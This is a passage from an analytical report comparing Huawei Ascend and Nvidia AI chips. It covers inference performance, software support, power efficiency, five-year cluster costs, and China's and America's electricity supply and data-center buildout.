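The most widely quoted comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is DeepSeek's finding that a Huawei 910C delivers about 60 percent of an Nvidia H100's performance in inference. The finding doesn't cover training. The 910C's peak FP16 speed is 76 percent of the H100's. If the 60 percent compares the speeds the chips actually reached, the 910C reached a share of its peak speed about four-fifths as large as the H100 did, and it takes about 1.7 of them to replace one H100, compared with 1.3 based on peak speed.

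Blablová and Rahman instead take the figure to mean 60 percent of the H100's theoretical peak, which gives 593 TFLOPS, or about 80 percent of the 910C's own peak. But in tests by SemiAnalysis, the H100 reached only 700 to 750 TFLOPS on large matrix multiplications. Sixty percent of that is 420 to 450 TFLOPS, or less than 60 percent of the 910C's peak. So whether the 910C looks more efficient than the H100 depends on what the 60 percent refers to. The result is also early, and the software for both chips has changed a great deal since.

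### Does scarcity improve the software?

Some people argue that export controls will strengthen Chinese chips. Developers who can't buy enough Nvidia hardware have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, find their faults and write software for them, which makes the chips more attractive to the next customer. Shan and Patel describe an exchange of this kind between Huawei, which needs a leading laboratory to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which needs computing power it can't buy elsewhere. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028, possibly 2027.

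DeepSeek's releases partly support the argument. When V3 and R1 came out, only Nvidia's CUDA ran them properly on the first day. Huawei's CANN also ran V4 properly on its first day, while AMD's software took weeks to catch up. DeepSeek had worked with Huawei before the V4 release, so this is evidence of what close cooperation can achieve. Other developers' models may not get the same support.

DeepSeek has also made its models easier to run on weaker networks. According to its V4 report, an expert in V4-Pro performs 6hd operations per token and exchanges 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token and d is the expert's inner width. That is 2d operations per byte, so an expert with an inner width of 2,048, as in Pangu Ultra MoE, performs 4,096 operations for every byte. A 910C can perform only 1,880 FP16 operations in the time its links take to send a byte,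 so in principle it can do all of this communication while it computes. Nvidia's customers can use the same technique, so it reduces the importance of the network more than it gives Huawei an advantage.

Chinese developers continued to train mostly on Nvidia hardware after US controls on AI chips began in October 2022. They could still buy versions made for China, and about a million Nvidia chips reached the country legally in 2024, compared with about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference but kept their Nvidia chips for training. Developers seem to change their habits only when chips are severely scarce.

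Software also improves without scarcity. AMD greatly sped up DeepSeek V4 within weeks, although most of its customers can also buy from Nvidia. Huawei would have good commercial reasons to improve CANN even without export controls. Shortages probably sped up DeepSeek's contribution, but a shortage of Ascend chips slows improvements to the software, because fewer outside developers can get the chips to test and fix it.

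AI agents may also make porting easier. The Shenzhen institute used one, AuraKernel, to tune some of its Ascend kernels. If such agents can take over most of this work, Nvidia's long head start in software will matter less.

Even so, better software can only use more of the speed the chips already have. The institute nearly tripled utilization on DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it started below 12 percent. Going from 34 to 50 percent, close to what Pangu Ultra achieved with a much simpler model, would add less than another factor of 1.5.

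## Energy use and total cost of domestic clusters

A Huawei cluster needs more chips than an Nvidia cluster to do the same work, so its owner has to buy more hardware, supply more electricity and build more data center space. Cheap power reduces only the electricity bill, so its benefit depends on how much extra electricity the chips use and on electricity's share of the total cost.

### Performance per watt

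Most comparisons of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 use estimates by SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists these estimates. The CloudMatrix draws about 559 kilowatts, including networking and storage, and delivers 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.86 kilowatts per PFLOPS. The Nvidia rack draws about 145 kilowatts for 180 PFLOPS, or 0.81 kilowatts per PFLOPS. Huawei's system therefore uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic.

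Patel and colleagues give two other ratios in their own article, 2.6 in the headline and 2.5 in the text. The 2.5 fits a higher estimate of the CloudMatrix's power draw, about 600 kilowatts, which ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also uses. A ratio of 2.6 would require about 630 kilowatts, so the headline figure probably comes from another version of the same estimate. All three ratios are based on estimates of the components' power draw, not on measurements.

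A Huawei 910C draws about 1.46 kilowatts, including its share of the switches and other equipment, compared with 2.01 kilowatts for each chip in the Nvidia rack. But the 910C is less than a third as fast as the Nvidia chip.

The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory. For each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, the CloudMatrix draws 455 watts and the Nvidia rack 252, a ratio of 1.8. For each terabyte of memory capacity, the ratio is 1.1. But if a customer can use 4-bit arithmetic on the Nvidia rack and has to use 8-bit on the 910C, the CloudMatrix needs 4.8 times as much electricity per operation.

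Real efficiency also depends on utilization, because when chips wait for data, a cluster's speed usually falls by more than its power draw. Patel and Nishball (2025) report in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that better software raised the H100's utilization from 34 to 54 percent during 2024 when training a model the size of GPT-3. At constant power, that would cut the electricity per token by 37 percent. If a CloudMatrix ran at 30 percent utilization and Nvidia's rack at 40, the CloudMatrix could use up to 3.1 times as much electricity per unit of training, rather than 2.3 times.

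The published results imply that one GB300 does the work of 2.4 to 5.2 Huawei 910Cs when serving models. If a GB300 drew as much power as a GB200, the Huawei chips would use 1.7 to 3.8 times as much electricity per token. The GB300 probably draws somewhat more, which would narrow the gap.

### The H20, the Ascend 950 and Rubin

The Financial Times estimates that Chinese chips are 30 to 50 percent less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, as Zuhair reports in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency*. Taken literally, this means they use 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. Nvidia slowed the H20's arithmetic far more than its memory, so the estimate probably describes serving models rather than training them.

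Huawei does not seem to have published the power draw of its Ascend 950 systems. If each 950 drew as much power as a 910C, including its share of the system's other equipment, the 1,024-chip version would need 1.5 megawatts for about 1,000 PFLOPS in FP8. That would be 3.6 times as much power per PFLOPS as the GB200 rack uses, and more than the CloudMatrix uses in 8-bit arithmetic. To match the CloudMatrix, the 950 would have to draw about a third less power than the 910C. It may well do so, because its logic dies contain 40 percent less silicon.

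If each card drew the same 1.46 kilowatts, Huawei's planned 256,000-card cluster would need roughly 370 megawatts before cooling. Matching its peak FP8 speed would take about 57,000 Nvidia B300s, which would use about 115 megawatts at the GB200's power draw. Huawei's cluster would need about 255 megawatts more, all delivered to a single campus.

Nvidia says its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. The figure probably describes a particular serving workload, on which better memory, links and software also help, because peak speeds alone can't explain it. A Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 rack in FP4, so to reach 5.4 times on peak speed alone it would have to draw only about 94 kilowatts, a third less than the GB200 rack.

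Gains in performance per watt vary greatly from model to model. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that a GB300 rack delivers up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only up to 10 times on Kimi K2.6. NVIDIA also reports that software alone improved performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in a month. These figures are the best points on each performance curve, so an ordinary customer should expect smaller gains.

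Huawei expects near-packaged optics to cut the network's power use in its Ascend 960 system by 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. That is 9 percent of what a 910C draws with its share of the equipment, which is worthwhile but small compared with a 2.3-fold gap.

### A five-year cost example

The table compares one CloudMatrix in China with 1.67 GB200 racks in the United States, the number needed to match its 300 PFLOPS. Running all year at full power, the CloudMatrix uses about 4.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and the Nvidia racks use about 2.1 GWh.

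A CloudMatrix costs about $8 million, according to a Financial Times figure cited by TrendForce. Patel and Nishball estimate that a large cloud company pays $3.1 million for one GB200 rack. The other prices, except for repairs, come from ChinaTalk, which assumes that electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States, and that construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. ChinaTalk also assumes that cooling and other overhead add 11 percent to the power the computers use. The example covers five years and includes only a third of the construction cost, because a building outlasts its chips.

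The repairs line is a guess of 3 percent of the hardware price per year for both systems. The CloudMatrix has thousands of optical transceivers that can fail, but Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that the copper links in Nvidia's racks were still unreliable and that nobody had completed a large training run on those racks.

| Cost over five years (million dollars) | CloudMatrix 384 in China | 1.67 GB200 racks in the US |
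|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 8.00 | 5.17 |
| Electricity for the computers | 1.47 | 0.95 |
| Electricity for cooling and other overhead | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Building | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Repairs | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Staff | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Total | 12.16 | 8.10 |

The Chinese system costs 50 percent more than the American one for the same peak speed, mostly because the hardware costs more. Electricity, including cooling, is about 13 percent of the total in both countries. Even with free power, the Chinese system would cost 30 percent more. For the totals to match at these power prices, Huawei would have to sell the CloudMatrix for about $4.5 million.

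China's cheaper power doesn't make the electricity bill smaller. The CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's system for the same amount of computing, so the two bills are equal only when the Chinese price is 43 percent of the American one (2.1 ÷ 4.9), or 3.9 cents if American power is 9 cents. ChinaTalk's average Chinese price of 6 cents is 67 percent of the American price, which makes the Chinese bill 54 percent higher. If Huawei's chips ran at 30 percent utilization and Nvidia's at 40, with no drop in power draw, the Chinese price would have to be below 32 percent of the American one for the Chinese bill to be smaller.

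The example leaves out interest and the wider network that joins systems into a cluster. Its American total is $1.54 per chip per hour. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* gives a July 2026 estimate of $1.86 for the same kind of rack, so the example is in the right range but probably somewhat low.

### Changing the assumptions

Subsidies can make the Chinese electricity bill lower than the American one. Some provinces cut the bills of data centers with domestic chips by up to half, according to Zuhair. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 6, the CloudMatrix's electricity would cost about $0.8 million over five years, including cooling. The system would still cost 40 percent more in total than the American one.

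Building in an expensive location costs more than a subsidy saves. Fortune (2026) reports electricity prices as low as 5 cents in the western provinces of Ningxia and Gansu, but 25 cents in Beijing and Shanghai. At 25 cents, electricity for the CloudMatrix would cost 6.8 million dollars over five years, almost as much as the hardware. Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* reports that most Chinese data centers are still in and around the big eastern cities, so many operators can't assume the western price. In the same article, Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies says these cities also have trouble supplying power and have restricted new data centers.

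Cooling matters less. The 11 percent overhead is typical of the largest American cloud companies, and an ordinary Chinese data center may have a higher one. If the overhead were 30 percent, the CloudMatrix's electricity bill would rise by less than $0.3 million. NVIDIA, which sells software to reduce such losses, says that cooling and other inefficiencies can leave only about 60 percent of grid power for useful work. Even then, the Chinese operator would spend about $2.4 million on electricity, or 19 percent of the total cost.

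Hardware prices have a much larger effect. ChinaTalk prices a GB200 rack at 2.6 million dollars instead of 3.1 million, which makes the CloudMatrix cost 70 percent more than equivalent Nvidia racks. Patel and Nishball put the price at 3.9 million with networking and storage, which reduces the difference to 26 percent, although a CloudMatrix buyer might also need to add some of these items.

The price of Huawei's 910C card has also risen, from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 in September, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, citing Reuters. For 384 cards, the increase is about 1.1 million dollars, or two-thirds of the cost of the CloudMatrix's electricity over five years.

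Idle hardware raises costs even more. Howard Yu of IMD Business School told Al Jazeera that the Chinese government estimates data center utilization at 20 to 30 percent. This is the share of capacity that customers use, not the share of peak speed that a busy chip achieves. A CloudMatrix in use a quarter of the time would cost about 3.6 times as much per unit of work as one in constant use, even if it drew no power while idle. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* attributes the many idle sites to speculative building and competition between local governments. New AI clusters may be much busier than the average data center, since Huawei says it sells every chip it can make.

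System lifetime hardly changes the cost comparison if it is the same for both systems. The CloudMatrix costs about 51 percent more than the American system over three or four years and 49 percent more over seven. But cheap electricity makes it worthwhile to keep old chips running longer. If the Chinese operator used its system for seven years and the American operator used its system for five, the extra cost per year would fall to 22 percent. The hardware would have to last that long, and customers would still have to want it.

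The cost comparison depends more on the choice of workload than on any of the electricity assumptions. The CloudMatrix costs 17 percent more than Nvidia racks for equal memory bandwidth and 30 percent less for equal memory capacity. It costs about three times as much for low-precision work, with FP4 on Nvidia's racks and 8-bit arithmetic on Huawei's.

The serving results give a similar range. In the example, a Huawei 910C costs 0.72 dollars per hour, or 47 percent as much as a GB200. If a GB300 cost the same as a GB200 and did 2.4 to 5.2 times the work of a 910C, serving on 910Cs would cost 1.1 to 2.4 times as much per token as serving on GB300s. A customer with long prompts and no need for fast answers would be near the lower end.

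### Published cost comparisons

ChinaTalk compares two data centers, one American and one Chinese, of 400 megawatts each over three years. After overhead and ordinary computers, each has 312 megawatts left for AI systems, enough for 2,154 American GB200 racks or 520 Chinese CloudMatrix systems. The American hardware costs 5.6 billion dollars and the Chinese hardware 4.2 billion. With construction, electricity and staff, the total is about 10.4 billion for the American site and 7.0 billion for the Chinese one, but the Chinese site does only about half as much computing.

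By ChinaTalk's numbers, the American site gets about 30 percent more computing speed per dollar. This assumes that chips perform 200 operations for every byte they read from memory. At that rate, the GB200 reaches 64 percent of its peak speed and the 910C reaches 82 percent, because the 910C has more memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed. But training usually supplies enough tokens to avoid this memory limit, and at peak speed the American advantage grows to 67 percent. The advantage almost disappears under the 200-operation assumption with Patel and Nishball's figure of 3.9 million dollars per rack.

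ChinaTalk also assumes the same amount of power for both countries. That is a sensible limit for an American company waiting for a grid connection, but a Chinese company is more likely to run out of chips. The 520 CloudMatrix systems contain almost 200,000 910C chips, about a third of the 610,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025.

The same article's figures don't support its claim that Nvidia's H200, which the Trump administration had decided to allow into China, would bring Chinese computing per dollar close to the American level. A Chinese site full of H200s would deliver 77 percent more computing than one full of CloudMatrix systems but cost about 2.4 times as much, so it would deliver less per dollar than either of the other two sites. Most of the difference comes from the price of an eight-chip server, put at $450,000, and large buyers may pay less. In this comparison,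 the H200 would benefit China mainly by supplementing its limited supply of domestic chips.

In *The Tortoise and the Hare in AI*, Powell bases the case for cheap power on prices more favorable to China, 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in large Chinese industrial regions and 12 cents in the United States. At those prices, a Chinese cluster could use three times as much electricity as an American one for the same bill. But Powell puts the electricity for training a trillion-parameter model on H100s at only about $80,000, which would buy 0.67 GWh at the US price.

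Patel and Nishball's measurements imply far more electricity for a smaller model. Training Llama 3 405B took 8.8 joules per token, or about 37 GWh for 15 trillion tokens. At 9 cents per kWh, that costs 3.3 million dollars, which is 11 percent of the 29.1 million dollars they estimate for the run. A mixture-of-experts model would need much less energy than a dense one of the same size, but Powell's figure still looks too low for a leading model. Even if it were right, a bill of 80,000 dollars would be too small to determine where a company trains.

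### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI assumes a price of 20,000 dollars for the Ascend 950DT and 40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, about half the sevenfold gap between single chips, and the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A customer whose work depends on bandwidth could therefore buy two 950DTs for the price of one B300 and get the same rated bandwidth, but would also have to pay to house and power the second chip.

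The assumed price is now too low. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or 37,255 dollars, for a 950DT card in September. The quote had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months, so even in July it was between 25,000 and 31,000 dollars. The comparison with Nvidia is inexact because the card includes components besides the chip and memory.

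The table uses the September price for the 950DT. For the other two Huawei chips, it uses the prices Wallstreetcn reported, 80,000 yuan for the 950PR and 110,000 yuan for the 910C. The B300's price is still Epoch AI's assumption.

| Chip | Price (dollars) | 8-bit TFLOPS per $1,000 | FP4 TFLOPS per $1,000 | Bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 40,000 | 113 | 338 | 200 |
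| Ascend 950DT | 37,300 | 27 | 54 | 107 |
| Ascend 950PR | 11,900 | 84 | 168 | 134 |
| Ascend 910C | 16,400 | 92 | none | 195 |

At the new price, the B300 offers 6.3 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, up from 3.4 times, and almost twice as much bandwidth. Huawei's other chips come much closer to the B300 per dollar. The 950PR, which uses cheaper memory, is within a factor of 1.4 in 8-bit arithmetic, and the older 910C nearly matches the B300 in bandwidth. The 950PR is therefore a far better buy than the 950DT for prefill.

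These chip prices exclude the network, which is expensive in Huawei's systems. At 8 million dollars, a CloudMatrix costs about 20,800 dollars per chip, compared with about 13,400 for the card alone at early 2026 prices. The total cost of newer systems is harder to determine from the available prices. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first 950DT cluster for foreign customers cost 1 billion yuan. At the September price, that would buy at most 4,000 cards, with nothing left for the building or network.

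Huawei's price claims are hard to check. *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports that the company promises 2.87 times the H20's serving performance from a 950PR at a quarter of the cost. If "cost" means the price of a card, an H20 would have to cost between $36,000 and $48,000, about as much as the far faster B300. If it means the cost per token, a 950PR would have to cost about 72 percent as much as an H20, which is easier to believe.

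Reuters attributes Huawei's recent price increases to the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory, which cheap electricity can't offset. Chinese AI companies have to pay the higher price, but the cost to China as a whole is lower, since any profit Huawei makes on the sale stays in the country and can pay for more research and production.

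## Electricity supply and data-center construction in China

Electricity is a small part of a cluster's cost, but a country can still run short of it. If Chinese companies can find power for their chips and American companies can't, China could make up for inefficient hardware by running much more of it. Zheng (2026) sets out this argument in *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race*, an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. In the article, Lin Boqiang, who heads an energy policy institute at Xiamen University, says China's ability to build cheap power quickly may offer a way around the American chip sanctions.

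### Installed capacity and delivered electricity

Capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most that power plants can produce at one moment. Terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the electricity they deliver over time. A 1 GW plant that ran at full power all year would deliver 8.76 TWh.

China leads the United States in both total generating capacity and annual additions, but by very different margins. Chinese capacity reached 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, about 540 GW more than a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). American companies added 53 GW, including 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

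The tenfold lead in new capacity overstates China's lead in new electricity, because 434 GW of the Chinese additions were solar and wind. These sources made up 47.3 percent of capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 percent of the year's output, according to China's State Council. These figures imply that a gigawatt of Chinese wind or solar delivers about 1.4 TWh a year, or 16 percent of what it would produce at continuous full power. At that rate, the wind and solar capacity added in 2025 should deliver about 610 TWh a year. That is still more than the growth in total American demand over the next five years, which the International Energy Agency's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* puts at a little over 420 TWh.

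The table compares China and the United States. The figures for Chinese electricity consumption come from S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), and those for American generation come from the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The data-center totals are derived from the increases forecast in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025).

| | China | United States |
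|---|---|---|
| Electricity in 2025 (TWh) | 10,368 (consumption) | 4,425 (generation) |
| Capacity added in 2025 (GW) | about 540 | 53 |
| Forecast growth in yearly demand, 2025 to 2030 (TWh) | 2,600 | 420 |
| Data-center demand in 2024 (TWh) | about 100 | about 185 |
| Data-center demand in 2030, forecast (TWh) | about 280 | about 425 |

The research firm Wood Mackenzie expects Chinese data centers to use 774 TWh in 2030, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). That is nearly three times the IEA's figure for China, and four-fifths of the 950 TWh that the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts for all the world's data centers that year. The two forecasts for China are hard to reconcile, and both depend on how many chips the country will have. Even the higher one is only 6 percent of Chinese electricity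 demand.

China's generating capacity is growing faster than its electricity demand. Capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, up 10.9 percent in a year (每日经济新闻, *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%*, 2026). Consumption rose only 3.7 percent in the first ten months (National Energy Administration [国家能源局], *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%*, 2026). As recently as July, the IEA had forecast 5.5 percent growth for the full year (*Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*). The average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power from January to October, about a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year before. Some of the decline comes from the growing share of solar, but weak demand probably also kept some plants from producing as much as they could.

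Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centers will need (Gordon, 2026, *China could be the ‘big winner’ in the AI race*). A rough calculation gives a similar figure for today. Chinese demand peaked at 1,551 GW in July 2026 (Chu, 2026, *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity*). Excluding wind and solar, China had about 2,050 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, some 500 GW more than that peak. Repairs, dry rivers and the reserve every grid needs would use up part of the margin.

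For the surplus to last until 2030, China has to keep building plants and batteries that can meet demand after dark. Thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, grew 6 percent in 2025 to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). That increase of about 85 GW is more than the United States added that year from all types of generation combined.

### Powering as much computing as Nvidia sells

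Suppose that Chinese factories could make as many Huawei chips as the country wanted. One estimate of Nvidia's output in 2026 is 23 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts every chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. Given the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and the power that each system needs per PFLOPS, matching Nvidia's output would take

CloudMatrix 384: 23 million × 0.99 PFLOPS × 1.86 kilowatts ≈ 42 GW

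GB200 NVL72: 23 million × 0.99 PFLOPS × 0.81 kilowatts ≈ 18 GW

before cooling. With 11 percent more for cooling and other overhead, the Huawei systems would need 47 GW. Running all year at full power, they would use about 410 TWh, or 4 percent of China's 2025 consumption.

China could supply that 410 TWh. The wind and solar farms it built in 2025 alone should generate one and a half times that amount a year, though coal plants or batteries would have to help at night. Adding that much for AI every year would be harder. The National Energy Administration expects China's total electricity demand to grow by around 600 TWh a year until 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). Another 410 TWh a year for AI would raise that growth by two-thirds, and China would have to build power plants faster or burn more coal in its existing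 ones.

The supply of chips is the unrealistic part of the example. It would take about 76,000 CloudMatrix systems with 29 million chips, but Huawei had deployed little more than 1,000 systems by September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Together, these would draw about 1 GW, including cooling. At its 2025 pace, China adds enough wind and solar in less than a week to supply that much electricity.

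### What Chinese data centers pay for power

The prices of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Ningxia and Gansu and 25 cents in Beijing and Shanghai come from Henry He, Baidu's chief financial officer. According to Gordon, he also told attendees at an investment bank's forum in Hong Kong that power can make up about 35 percent of the cost of inference. Electricity was only 13 percent of the total in the five-year CloudMatrix example, but its share would be 39 percent at 25 cents and 11 percent at 5 cents, so the two figures are compatible if he meant eastern prices.

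He's eastern price may be a peak-hour price rather than an average. The Strategist reports that small solar projects sell their output for as little as 0.19 yuan (about 3 cents) per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 yuan (about 6 cents) in parts of the east. Customers also pay grid charges, but these are unlikely to raise the price from 6 cents to 25.

At the other extreme, Zheng cites a Washington Post calculation that Chinese data centers pay about 3 cents, a third of the American price. But power is not cheap for all Chinese users. Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) quotes the IEA's finding that in 2025 energy-intensive industries in the European Union paid over twice as much for electricity as American ones and nearly 50 percent more than Chinese ones. So such industries paid at least a third more in China than in the United States. Chinese data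 centers get their low prices from location and subsidies.

The largest known subsidies are in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which cut the electricity bills of large data centers by up to half. Only sites that run on domestic chips qualify, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Zuhair. The newspaper estimates that the least efficient domestic chips use twice as much electricity as Nvidia's H20 for the same work. An operator who switched to them from the H20 and had its bill halved would therefore pay the same as before, and the provincial government would bear the cost of the extra power.

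Alongside the subsidies, the central government ordered state-backed data centers in November 2025 to replace foreign AI chips with domestic ones, according to MLex's *China's AI push banks on cheap power to offset chip-efficiency gap* (2025). Operators who had no choice of chip needed help with running costs. MLex calls the savings from moving to regions with cheap power a temporary reprieve. The Strategist also reads the subsidies as a sign of weak demand, since cheaper power encourages operators to use capacity that would otherwise stand idle.

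### East Data, West Computing

China's cheapest power is in the west, but most of its data-center customers are in the east. Through its East Data, West Computing program, the government is trying to move computation west instead of sending electricity east. Western sites are supposed to handle energy-intensive work that can wait, such as training, while eastern sites handle work that needs an immediate response. The west's cooler climate also reduces cooling costs.

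The program had produced 633 large data centers by 2024, according to The Strategist. Wood Mackenzie expects the eight national computing hubs to keep more than 70 percent of the country's computing capacity through 2060. But the local grids in some hubs are already short of capacity, a problem that Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, raised about very large clusters. Wood Mackenzie therefore expects some new sites to go to other areas with plenty of wind and sun.

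One remedy is to build more long-distance power lines. Zheng reports that China aims to have 420 GW of transmission capacity between regions by 2030. Another is direct supply, in which a wind or solar farm sends electricity directly to a nearby data center. China's current five-year plan encourages combining computing with renewable power, and energy policies now support direct supply.

Ningxia's low electricity prices and strong interest in data centers make it a natural place for a direct-supply project. Huawei's planned 256,000-card cluster would need about 410 MW, including cooling, if each card drew as much power as a 910C. A direct-supply project would need about 2.6 GW of wind and solar capacity to generate as much electricity as the cluster would use in a year. China built more than 160 times that capacity in 2025. But the solar panels would stop generating every evening while the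 chips kept running, so the site would still need very large batteries or a strong grid connection.

### Construction in China and delays in the United States

A data center can be running within two to three years, according to the IEA, but power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a June 2026 presentation by Kauf, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the causes of delay, along with memory and advanced packaging for chips.

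China is well placed on the electrical items in that list. It has about 60 percent of the world's capacity to make transformers, according to Zheng. State Grid, China's main utility, invested about 650 billion yuan in 2025 and wants to build lines "moderately ahead of demand". American utilities answer to many state and federal regulators, which makes it harder to build a national network in advance.

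Electricity statistics give some idea of how fast Chinese data centers are growing. Internet data services used 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, 40.8 percent more than a year earlier. The increase is equivalent to about 3.5 GW of equipment running around the clock. This official category evidently leaves out many data centers. In the first half of 2026, consumption in the category was 49.4 TWh, close to its total for all of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026). The IEA's estimate for all Chinese data centers in 2024 is about twice that total. If the data centers left out grew equally fast, the total increase would be about 7 GW.

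The 47 GW of Huawei systems in the example would require China to build data centers nearly seven times as fast. Buildings, cooling equipment and skilled staff would probably run short before electricity did.

Connecting to the grid has become a serious obstacle in the United States. Texas, one of the main centers of construction, had an estimated 474 GW of connection requests by August 2026, about nine times the capacity the entire country added in 2025. Many of these projects will never go ahead, which makes it hard for the grid operator to know what to build. Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center in the queue and that the operator delayed its review. BloombergNEF analysts thought the pause put 20 percent of planned American data-center capacity at risk of delay,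 according to Walton's *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (2026).

In September, Abbott went further and told the state's environmental regulator to suspend data-center permits until the audit was finished (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026) dates the order to September 21. The grid operator expected to finish the audit by December. DCD also reported that Loudoun County in Virginia had voted to pause new applications. Such delays come from local politics as well as a shortage of power plants, so more generating capacity alone wouldn't end them.

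Some American developers are trying to avoid the grid by burning natural gas on site. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects, and the IEA's satellite tracking shows that about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. On-site plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the demand they serve because they have no grid as backup. Turbines are also scarce. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Morgan Stanley, whose forecast Zheng cites, expects American data centers to be 44 GW short of power by 2028. That is more than twice the power Nvidia's entire 2026 output would need, including cooling, if it were all installed in GB200 racks.

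### Idle data centers

China's fast construction has also left some data centers underused. Some western sites use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, according to The Strategist, compared with a policy goal of more than 60 percent. Local officials wanted to attract investment and raise their region's output, so they offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks whether or not there was demand. Shaanxi built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks even though it was not one of the program's hubs. Guizhou, often presented as the program's model province, has not made a profit on its data centers. Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

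Much of this capacity is spread over small sites. China had 268 EFLOPS of computing power in 2024. If the program's 633 large data centers held all of it, they would have averaged about 0.42 EFLOPS each. That is less than two CloudMatrix systems provide, if the national figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. A developer can serve a model from many such sites but can't easily train one across them, because the chips have to exchange results at every training step.

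Distance adds little to a chatbot's response time, although The Strategist also blames it, arguing that inference needs a quick response and therefore has to happen near the user. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so 2,000 kilometers between a western data center and an eastern user add about 20 milliseconds to the round trip. This delay occurs once per answer, not once per token. At 50 milliseconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds, so a user would not notice the extra delay. Distance matters more for real-time control, financial trading and customers moving large amounts of data. Many remote sites also lacked good fiber connections and had trouble finding skilled workers.

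The idle sites may be weak evidence about newer ones built for AI. The government planned many of the older data centers before the current demand for accelerators, and ordinary servers cannot replace a CloudMatrix. China can have empty data centers and still be short of AI computing. Huawei says it sells every chip it can make, and DeepSeek had to limit its V4 service because it had too few chips.

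The electricity figures support this reply to some extent. An empty building uses little power, so a 41 percent rise in consumption means companies are switching on a great deal of new equipment. But chips waiting for data use almost as much electricity as busy ones, so the figures don't measure how much useful work the equipment does. They also don't separate new sites from old ones, or AI from other services. Growth had slowed to 34.7 percent by October. Beijing still considers idle capacity a problem. It now requires every data center to reach 60 percent utilization and forbids new large ones in cities where existing sites are below 50 percent.

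If the idle sites contain AI chips, they are wasting China's scarcest AI input. Raising their utilization from 20 or 30 percent to 60 percent would double or triple their output without any new chips, which cheap power could not do.

### When power becomes the limit

A country's computing is limited by its chips or its power, whichever runs out first. An American company with a 1 GW site and no shortage of chips would get about 1.1 million PFLOPS from GB200 racks, but less than half a million from CloudMatrix systems, which are less power-efficient. A Chinese company with 100,000 Huawei 910C chips has about 75,000 PFLOPS, and more electricity would not increase that.

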